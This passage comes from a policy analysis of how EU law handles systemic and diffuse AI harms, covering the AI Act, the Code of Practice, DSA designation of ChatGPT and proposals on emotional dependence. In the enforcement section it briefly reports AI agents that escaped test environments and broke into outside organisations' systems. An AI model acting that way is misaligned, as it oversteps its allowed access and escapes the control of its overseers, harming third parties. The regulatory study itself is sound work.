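| Companionship and dependence | Heavier use goes with loneliness and dependence; cause unproven | Transparency | The same |
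| Loss of skill in colonoscopy | Mixed: a fall in Poland, no significant change in Norway | High-risk, as a medical device (August 2028) | Risk management; human oversight; monitoring after sale |
| Loss of learning through homework chatbots | Strong for the short term, from a randomised experiment | Transparency | Tell users it is a machine; mark AI output |
| Sameness in writing and ideas | Strong in the laboratory; wider harm unproven | Transparency | Mark AI output, with an exception for standard editing |
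| Bias in hiring tools | Strong that models can be biased; less known about commercial programs | High-risk, under Annex III (December 2027) | Bias checks; risk management; human oversight; monitoring after sale |

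## Systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

The transparency rules don't require anyone to assess how a homework chatbot affects learning. The company that trained the chatbot's underlying model may have to, because a separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models regardless of how people use them. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

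### Which models have systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
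3. The effects can spread at scale through the companies that build products on the model, and through their customers.

The second part of the Act's definition is broad enough to cover almost any diffuse harm, but the first is much narrower. Under the Act, a danger to the whole of society is not systemic unless it is specific to the most capable models. Bank supervisors, by contrast, call a risk systemic if it threatens the whole financial system, whichever banks it comes from.

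Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers that international bodies identified, such as biological weapons, models that copy themselves and harmful bias.

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers usually estimate the figure for a language model like this:

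training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The provider must then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics, as the consultancy EY (2025) explains.

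The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel. It considers criteria such as the number of users, and says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

A provider can count training operations before anyone uses the model, so the threshold is easy to apply. But the count is a poor guide to a model's effects on society. A model just below the threshold could have 200 million users, while one just above it could have very few. The Commission could designate the popular model as posing systemic risk, though its provider might still argue that its harms are not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

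Once a model is in this group, Article 55 gives its provider four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

### Why the legislators added the chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments in the Council began to draft some in 2022, because one model could be built into many high-risk systems whose providers knew little about how it worked. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months.

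In June 2023, Parliament proposed requiring providers of "foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models, to look for risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable.

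Parliament's version covered more models and named the societal interests providers had to consider. The final definition includes effects on society as a whole, but it lets providers ignore societal harms that less advanced models cause just as easily.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turned uncertainty about general-purpose AI models into a flexible legal category without resolving it. The Act's wording supports this. The Act left much of the decision about which risks count to a code of practice.

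### From a broad definition to four named risks

The voluntary Code of Practice shows providers one way to comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, four working groups took part, three of them on systemic risk. The final version of the Code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, appeared in July 2025.

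Companies can comply without signing the Code, and signing does not legally guarantee compliance. Only official technical standards create a presumption of compliance, and the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. In practice, this makes the Code the most detailed account of what systemic risk means.

A company that signs must always assess four risks:

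| Named risk | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on infrastructure |
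| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

For other risks, the provider first lists what could go wrong, drawing on examples in an appendix. The examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, democratic processes and economic security, as well as concentration of power and false content. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

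The provider also has more freedom in judging these other risks. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For a risk it has identified itself, it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

### How discrimination left the list

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) let participants comment on the draft's list of systemic risks and other sections. Later versions changed where discrimination was placed.

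| Version | Position of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Named systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Named systemic risk, limited to illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Among additional risks that a provider might consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | Non-discrimination is an example that providers must draw on when they list possible risks |

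Industry groups wanted a shorter list and argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. In March 2025, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and other negotiators wrote to the Commission to protest that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information.

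The critics won a partial concession. The final text makes considering the wider list a fixed step in the procedure, but the provider still decides whether anything on it is a systemic risk of its model.

The legal argument for removing discrimination is fairly good. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter say the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A simple program from 2015 can discriminate against older job applicants, so discrimination in general is not specific to the newest models. A new model may still discriminate in ways that older ones could not, for example by guessing an applicant's ethnicity from small details of style.

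The same argument is weaker than it seems, because the other risks are not new either. People manipulated voters and broke into computers long before language models existed. Under the Code, the test is whether a model makes such acts much easier or more damaging. The drafters could have applied the same test to discrimination, for instance by considering whether one model's bias could affect far more decisions than a single employer's prejudice.

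Baldwin and Black's three drivers of risk construction therefore appear again, though the habits of thought differ. Product safety shaped the high-risk list, while the Code uses methods from computer security and AI safety research, including adversarial testing, attack scenarios and estimates of what a malicious group could achieve with the model. These methods suit a danger that involves an attacker or a runaway model, but they fit less well when the harm is unintended and spread across millions of ordinary conversations.

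*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* groups the risks quite differently. It uses the term "systemic risks" for the way a few powerful companies drive the technology, which it predicts will centralise power and disrupt society. In the Code, concentration of power is one example on the longer list.

### A slow harm in the Code's procedure

Suppose a provider is assessing whether emotional dependence on its chatbot is a systemic risk. It has to consider this because public mental health is on the list of examples. It then compares the risk with the characteristics in another appendix of the Code. The answers in this table are illustrative.

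| Characteristic | Help with a biological weapon | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities (essential) | Largely | Doubtful, since simpler chatbots can also cause it |
| Increases with the number of users | Somewhat | Yes |
| Can happen quickly | Yes | No |
| Difficult to reverse | Yes | Sometimes |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage | Yes | No |

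Only the first of these characteristics is essential. The Code also requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, which a popular chatbot could have. The other characteristics only contribute to the judgement, and one of them, growth with the number of users, favours treating dependence as systemic. The procedure therefore doesn't exclude slow harms, but it makes them harder to include because the provider can stop at the first row.

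Wrong answers on news and voting fit even less well. Models tend to make fewer factual mistakes as they improve, so the most advanced model may have the lowest error rate. The total harm it causes could still grow if many more people use and trust it. Recital 110 covers this possibility by stating that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. A provider that considers only capabilities would miss this increase in harm.

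Of the four named risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to a diffuse harm. The Code mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. A chatbot that gradually shifts millions of users towards one party would count as harmful manipulation if someone had designed or used it to do so. But the Code defines the risk as "strategic distortion", which would not normally cover an assistant that is carelessly wrong about a deadline.

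Whether a provider decides that dependence is a systemic risk also affects who is responsible for it inside the company. The Code requires a provider to assign people to oversee, own, monitor and check its systemic risks (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). If the provider decides that dependence is not a systemic risk, the Code doesn't require anyone to be in charge of it.

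### What one model's provider can find

The chapter can catch some harms that the high-risk rules can't. If ten hiring programs inherit the same error from one language model, the model's provider can find the error by testing the model, and one correction could improve all ten. The earlier argument that nothing else in the Act counts effects across systems is therefore too strong for this kind of harm.

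The provider must also monitor the model after release. The Code suggests collecting complaints from users, talking to affected groups and supporting independent research. It also requires providers to gather information that is not tied to one model, which they can do through surveys or community consultations. A provider that used these methods to follow users for several years could discover that they were losing skills or growing more dependent.

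Incident reporting also covers more than it does under the high-risk rules. A general chatbot or a text companion is usually not high-risk, so Article 73 does not require reports about it. But if it runs on a model with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the model's provider to report serious incidents. Under the Code, these include serious harm to a person's mental health, and the first report is due within 15 days after the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The report may give approximate dates and describe patterns in aggregate data, which suits slow harms better than a form designed for sudden accidents. The harm must still be serious, so a slight increase in loneliness among a million users would probably not lead to a report.

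The procedure is weak on harms that several providers' models cause together. If 25 models use much the same metaphors for time, such as rivers and weavers, each provider can truthfully say that people would read those metaphors even without its model. The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk. But each provider judges whether its own model's risks are acceptable, and no one in the procedure sets a combined limit, as an environmental agency could for a thousand farms.

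The AI Office could do some of this work because it receives reports from every signatory. If five companies each described a slight bias against older applicants, the office could compare their reports. The Code does not require this, and the comparison would work only if the companies had all looked for the bias in a similar way.

Another gap is that Article 55 doesn't cover models below the threshold unless the Commission designates them, even if they power popular companions or homework apps. The chairs, however, warned in 2025 that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to raise or refine the threshold so that the duties would continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

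Both complaints can be right, because they concern different dangers. A higher threshold makes sense for biological weapons if only the best models provide much help, but it makes little sense for diffuse harm, since a cheap model in a popular app may do more harm than a better one that few people can afford.

### What companies say they look for

Companies' published frameworks concentrate on sudden and severe harm. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its examples of severe harm were the death or grave injury of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Many small losses could in theory add up to that much damage, but tracking these three categories would not lead the company to look for them.

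The companies disagree about whether their frameworks should cover manipulation. In the same version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, to cover models that could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a template to help developers apply the Code. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the Safety and Security chapter and addresses "potential catastrophic risks". This focus suggests that specialists consider that chapter the most important part of the Code, though the template isn't any company's policy.

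These documents do not show everything that companies do. Developers also test for bias and publish some of the results in the reports that accompany new models. The framework that a signatory sends to the AI Office can also contain more than the public version, since the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Still, researchers often cannot learn from public sources how a provider judged the risk to public mental health.

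### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require providers to reduce risks. Violations can cost providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that more than 30 companies received requests. The safety questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release.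 The office separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

The most prominent cases so far involve AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

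Whether the Act covers such cases is disputed. Some lawyers point to its exemption for research and testing before a product is on the market. The Commission answers that the duties for advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, quoted by Soares, traces the difficulty to the Act's origin as a product law. Even the rules that apply regardless of intended purpose depend on when a company places a model on the market.

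A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The steps reported so far are requests and warnings.

None of the reported questions is about a slow societal harm, though those on monitoring could lead the AI Office to one. It would be unfair to fault the Office for starting with agents that hack other companies, but its choice fits Baldwin and Black's expectation that regulators prioritize visible events for which the public would blame them.

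In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the required report. If a company can fail to report an event with a date and a known target, the office can hardly rely on reports to discover a gradual loss of skill.

The European Commission's description of systemic risk is slightly broader than the Code's list. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, named the Code's four risks and added "threats to fundamental rights". The announcement can't change the Code, but a signatory that has concluded its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights should expect to explain why.

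The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers to report violations, and companies that build on a model can report its provider. A hiring software firm that notices a bias inherited from a model could therefore report the bias, as long as it can point to a rule the provider has broken.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow damage

The best defence of the short list is that it makes the duties enforceable. A provider can test whether its model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, and the AI Office can repeat the test. If every provider had to assess all effects on society, many would write long, vague reassurances that no one could check. The office also has few people to review assessments. Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs had called for 100 in its AI safety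 unit.

Catastrophes such as epidemics also deserve priority because no one can undo them afterwards, whereas a provider that discovers its chatbot makes people lonely can change the chatbot.

The point about enforcement is persuasive for a decline in public trust, which has many causes and no accepted test. Discrimination is easier to test for, and the AI Office can repeat a test with identical CVs under different names more cheaply and safely than a test on biological weapons, so the point is weak there. If discrimination doesn't belong on the short list, it must be because it isn't specific to advanced models or because other laws deal with it.

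The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an AI catastrophe could develop gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" path, on which a very powerful AI system causes a disaster abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, on which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken institutions. A shock that society could once have absorbed then leads to collapse. A regulator that looks for one dangerous model might see nothing alarming until very late, because the harms add up across many systems.

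Kasirzadeh describes a possible mechanism but does not measure it, and voters, courts and companies might respond long before a collapse. Her argument weakens the assumption that a regulator can safely leave slow harms until later because there will be time to correct them, though it doesn't show that wrong news answers will end in catastrophe. The Code allows for her concern to a small extent, since a tendency to trigger other risks or chain reactions counts towards calling a risk systemic.

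The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI developers have little incentive to prevent diffuse societal harms because the harms fall on other people. He also found that the proposed AI Act neglected general-purpose systems, malicious use, and damage to social and political institutions. The final Act deals directly with general-purpose models, and the Code covers much of the malicious use. Protection against institutional damage is the weakest of the three because, except for manipulation, it depends mostly on which risks providers choose to identify.

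But Kolt is mainly concerned with rare and extreme events, and he wants regulators to give more weight to the worst outcomes. The list of four named risks has close to the same focus. He also recommends using several different regulatory strategies at once, so that a mistake in one doesn't leave society unprotected. On that view, a short list for catastrophes is reasonable as long as regulators have another way to detect slow damage.

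The Code's list of named risks is easier to extend than Annex III. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, while a revised Code could name any risk that fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years. A review could make large-scale discrimination a named risk again, with a measurable test, and leave harms that are harder to measure to the general procedure. But companies can refuse to sign the Code. Meta declined to sign the 2025 version, saying it went beyond the Act, and a longer list could persuade others to do the same.

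## Other laws and other ways to regulate diffuse harm

Other EU laws may address harms that the AI Act's high-risk tier misses. During the Grok scandal, for example, the Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA is the EU law best suited to diffuse harm because its main duties are based on effects on society and apply regardless of a service's purpose.

### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

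The strictest duties in the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires each of them to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The company has to consider:

- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
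- effects on public debate, elections and public security
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being

Under Article 35 of the DSA, the company must then reduce the risks it has found, for instance by redesigning a feature or changing an algorithm. The DSA can treat a risk as systemic even if simple software causes it, whereas the AI Act's rules for models cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The DSA also covers the social media recommender systems that Parliament tried to add to Annex III of the AI Act.

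The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this designation, which also requires an independent audit every year, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. No other chatbot appears to have received it by early December.

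It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that most conversations may fall outside the designation. The DSA should apply if a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not if the user discusses whom to vote for.

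Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) make a reasonable argument for wider coverage in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They point out that Article 34 of the DSA extends to a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. If the Commission accepts this, OpenAI will have to assess whether long conversations make people dependent. Otherwise, the assessment could cover wrong voting deadlines found on the web but leave out companionship.

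Access to data may be as useful as the assessments. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data from these companies to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers studying ChatGPT could use the same right to look for slow harms that never appear in an incident database.

The DSA also has a partial remedy for harms that several companies cause together. Article 35 requires the board of national regulators, with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. But each company still assesses only itself, and the size threshold creates a gap like the one in Ireland's septic tank rules. Twenty companion apps with five million users each would have 100 million users between them, but none would be large enough to have to assess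 its systemic risks. Hiring programs and medical software are also exempt from this duty because they are not platforms or search engines.

The two laws also overlap. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model built into one of these large services is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork but makes the quality of the DSA assessment more important.

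### Where proof of individual damage matters

The General Data Protection Regulation applies when an organisation processes information about identifiable people. It covers hiring programs, and companion chatbots that store what lonely users tell them. A data protection authority can act without finding anyone who has suffered a loss. Italy's authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika 5 million euros in 2025, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out. But someone who wants compensation must prove damage. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a violation alone is not enough, although the damage can be minor. That case concerned Austria's postal service, which had estimated people's political leanings. The regulation does little about a wrong voting deadline or a loss of variety in writing, because neither harm comes from misusing someone's personal data.

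Consumer law covers manipulation and misleading claims by businesses. Authorities judge most practices by their likely effect on an average consumer, so they don't have to identify a victim. Under the Representative Actions Directive, consumer groups can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that any individual lost money, though they must show losses to win compensation. The AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way. Consumer law can therefore stop diffuse harm such as that caused by a chatbot that pressures millions of users into small purchases. It offers little to a job applicant, who is not the hiring program's customer, or to a student who can't do algebra because she relied on a homework chatbot that doesn't mislead or manipulate her.

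Product liability law is better suited to delayed harm. The EU's new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, but the limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a scanning program missed a patient's tumour, the patient would have time to sue, and a court could presume the program defective if its complexity made proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. People cannot use it to claim for discrimination or for 50 euros lost through a chatbot's mistake. The Commission proposed another directive to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

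The need to prove individual damage is thus mainly an obstacle to compensation. Public authorities can often act without such proof if a company has broken a rule, but for several of the slow harms no such rule exists yet.

### Two proposals about dependence

The Commission proposed rules on emotional dependence and addictive design in autumn 2026. Both proposals still need the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become law.

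Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act of 17 September would cover both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

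This is a direct attempt to regulate cumulative harm. A chatbot might tell a child that it missed her, promise always to be there and invite her back whenever she feels misunderstood. Each message looks harmless, as Roeingh points out, but months of them may lead her to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. A provider would have to test for this reliance before it had months of data, and nobody has clearly defined the boundary between attachment and dependence.

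The proposal's rule on memory shows how hard it is to write such duties. The rule would normally bar chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, because memory makes the relationship feel continuous. It makes an exception for safety, since a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before could miss a danger. The article would not protect the lonely man who stays up with his companion every night, because he is an adult.

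The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, might help him. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its clarification that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Pressuring a user to stay for another hour could then be an unfair practice even if the user buys nothing.

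In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights is less satisfied with the remedy. Article 17 recognises that endless scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent. An off switch is also a weak remedy for slow harm because people have to notice the harm before they look for the switch.

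The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly 30 euros for each of about 450 million people. The figure depends on many assumptions, but it shows that the Commission can add up small losses across a population to justify a law.

The proposal would also be easier to update than the AI Act's list of bans. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could add manipulative designs to a blacklist by delegated act, although this may raise legal questions about how much power legislators can hand to it.

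### Choosing the harm before the tool

These laws give regulators many separate duties but make no one responsible for a harm that spans several of them. Malcolm Sparrow advises regulators to "pick important problems and fix them". He would have an agency identify and study a harm before choosing its tools, whatever powers it usually relies on. As Baldwin and Black describe his approach, the agency would keep a portfolio of projects, each with a defined harm and people responsible for reducing it.

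Suppose an authority decided to tackle the problem that older applicants in one city get too few interviews. It could compare results across employers, test the most common hiring programs with identical CVs and find out whether the programs share a language model. If they do, it could ask the model's provider for a correction. If they don't, it might press employers to change how they use the programs' scores. The authority would be assessing the shortage of interviews itself, so it could catch cumulative harm that no provider could see in its own data.

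Baldwin and Black object that choosing problems is as political as choosing risks. The same lack of job interviews could be described as a problem of biased software, prejudiced employers or outdated skills, and each description points to a different solution. Sparrow concedes that defining a problem is "an inherently messy business". A harm that nobody has noticed is also unlikely to enter the portfolio.

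Regulators can also neglect future problems because they are busy with present ones. Baldwin and Black cite the official inquiry into the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, which found that Britain's financial regulator had focused on immediate problems, such as the mis-selling of financial products, and spent little time on the apparently remote possibility that a large bank would fail. An AI authority busy with visible harms could similarly neglect a slow loss of skill.

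The way an agency is funded can also pull its attention back to individual firms. Environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland rely on licence fees, and the companies that pay them want to see inspectors on their sites. It is harder to charge anyone for studying a practice across a thousand farms. An authority that takes on Sparrow-style projects would therefore need some funding that doesn't depend on individual companies.

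These objections do not make Sparrow's approach worse than risk-based regulation. Its greater drawback is legal uncertainty, because a company can't know which problem an authority will choose next. This matters little if the projects only guide research and inspections, but a lot if they create new duties. National authorities could already organise their work this way without amending the AI Act. But they could use the Act's powers only against systems it covers, so they would soon run out of powers to use in a project on image search.

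### Reviewing and sampling low risks

Black and Baldwin propose a more modest change that keeps the risk tiers and adds checks on the lower ones. They worked with the environmental regulators of Britain and Ireland to develop a framework for choosing how to intervene in each of their four types of low risk and for reviewing that choice later.

Applied to the earlier AI examples, the framework might lead an authority to the following choices.

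| Type of low risk | Example | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent and stable | App that names cats | None until the next general review |
| Net and stable | Chatbot with safeguards on medical advice | Occasional tests of the safeguards |
| Inherent, but may change or accumulate | News summariser | Tracking the number of users; sampling answers |
| Net, but may change or accumulate | Companion chatbot | Both kinds of check; a notice from the provider when it changes the training |

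Sampling can answer a question that a complaints system can't. For example, it could show whether the general assistant described earlier costs 0.2% or 0.02% of its users money each year. If each user has a probability *p* of losing money, the chance of finding at least one such user in a random sample of *n* people is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2%, a sample of 1,500 users has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. A sample of 15,000 would normally contain about 30 affected users at the higher rate and only 3 at the lower one, enough to tell the two rates apart. The authority would not have to assess all 300 million users or wait for any of them to complain.

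This method works best for harms that are diffuse and quick to appear. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare them with people who didn't use the system. Sampling one product would also miss a harm that is visible only when several products are studied together, so the review has to group systems by activity, for example by testing all popular homework chatbots together.

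The burden on companies would be low, since most would hear from the authority only if it found something. Their tier would stay the same in the meantime, so they would lose little certainty. The burden on public authorities would be higher, particularly for the AI Office, which has a small evaluation unit.

Part of this design needs no new law. Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels, for use when the Commission reviews the Act's lists. The office could include a check for harms that accumulate. Anyone can also test a public chatbot from outside, as the broadcasters did. A duty to report user numbers or changes in training for low-risk systems would require an amendment.

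### What environmental law can offer

Black and Baldwin want regulators to manage risks better, whereas the legal scholar Margot Kaminski asks what lawmakers give up by treating AI's harms as risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that risk regulation tends to fix a technology's problems so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should. In her view, it handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly and can present political choices as technical ones. It also does not normally compensate people for injuries, and it lacks the feedback that regulators and companies get from lawsuits.

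The AI Act partly avoids the first problem because it bans some uses. The other problems apply well to the Act, especially where a provider has to decide what level of discrimination is "acceptable". Kaminski gives good reasons to keep liability law alongside risk assessments. But lawsuits provide little feedback about diffuse harm, because few victims sue.

Smuha finds a remedy that doesn't depend on individual victims in EU environmental law. Besides her proposed public impact assessments for AI, she wants independent bodies to monitor AI's effects on society and publish their findings. She also wants people to have the right to get information, take part in public decisions and go to court, without having to prove that they were harmed themselves.

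The environmental group BUND challenged a permit for a coal-fired power plant in Lünen, Germany, near a nature reserve. German law allowed the group to rely only on rules that protect individuals, so it could not use conservation rules, which protect the public in general. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice decided that environmental groups must be able to invoke EU conservation rules anyway. A similar right for AI would let a campaign group challenge a council's hiring program because of its effect on equality in the city, without finding a rejected applicant willing to sue.

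Monitoring would help more with harms that nobody has noticed yet. Baldwin and Black mention that environmental agencies in Britain and Ireland included certain emissions in their risk frameworks because they had to report them to the European Environment Agency. A duty to measure something can therefore lead regulators to consider it. If hospitals had to report how well doctors perform without AI, national figures would show a decline in skill even if no medical device had malfunctioned.

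Smuha's design would cover more societal and delayed harm than the others, and it would be among the most expensive. Public comments and court cases take months, which is tolerable for a power station that will run for forty years but awkward for software that changes every week. Legislators could limit the full procedure to public bodies and very widely used systems. The Commission could fund monitoring now and recommend the rest in the Act's general review, but new rights to take part and sue would need the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

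### Sorting by how damage spreads

Black and Murray's 2019 paper offers a way to sort AI systems by how damage spreads and whether compensation can repair it, rather than by stated purpose. A refund would repair the one-euro overcharge in the earlier payment example, so liability may be enough there. Hiring programs that share an error spread harm through a labour market, and money can repair only some of it, which would justify testing beforehand as well as compensation. If a generation of doctors lost the ability to find adenomas without AI, payments would not restore it, so hospitals might have to keep doctors practising that skill from the start.

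This design would catch systemic harm that builds up across many purposes. Companies would find it hard to apply, because a provider knows what its program is for but not how many competing programs make the same mistakes. A legislator would have to do the sorting, and would probably end up with another list. The Commission can already use some of the same reasoning under the Article 7 criteria, but replacing intended purpose as the main test would mean rewriting the Act.

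### Rules for companies as a whole

The largest unit of assessment under discussion is the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying rules to companies based on features such as their spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover the company's behavior as a whole, including how it trains models, uses them internally and protects them.

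Such a rule could help with harm spread across one company's products. Suppose a developer offers a companion, a homework chatbot and a news summariser. A reviewer who looked at the whole company might notice that all three products keep people using them for longer than they intended, because the developer trains its models to maximise engagement. Separate assessments could miss that common cause. The reviewer would still miss errors that the developer shares with its competitors.

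A spending or revenue threshold is also easy to check in a company's accounts, and it exempts small firms. But it is a crude guide to harm, because a small company can build a very popular AI companion on someone else's model.

A law can assess developers instead of intended uses and still miss diffuse harms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. It requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. A diffuse harm that cost the public ten billion dollars over ten years would not meet this definition.

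The AI Act already has a few rules of this kind, such as fines based on turnover and central supervision of companies that build systems on their own models. The Commission could not use its review powers to add a general duty on large developers to assess the combined effects of their products. It could propose such a duty, but Parliament and the Council would have to decide which harms to include.
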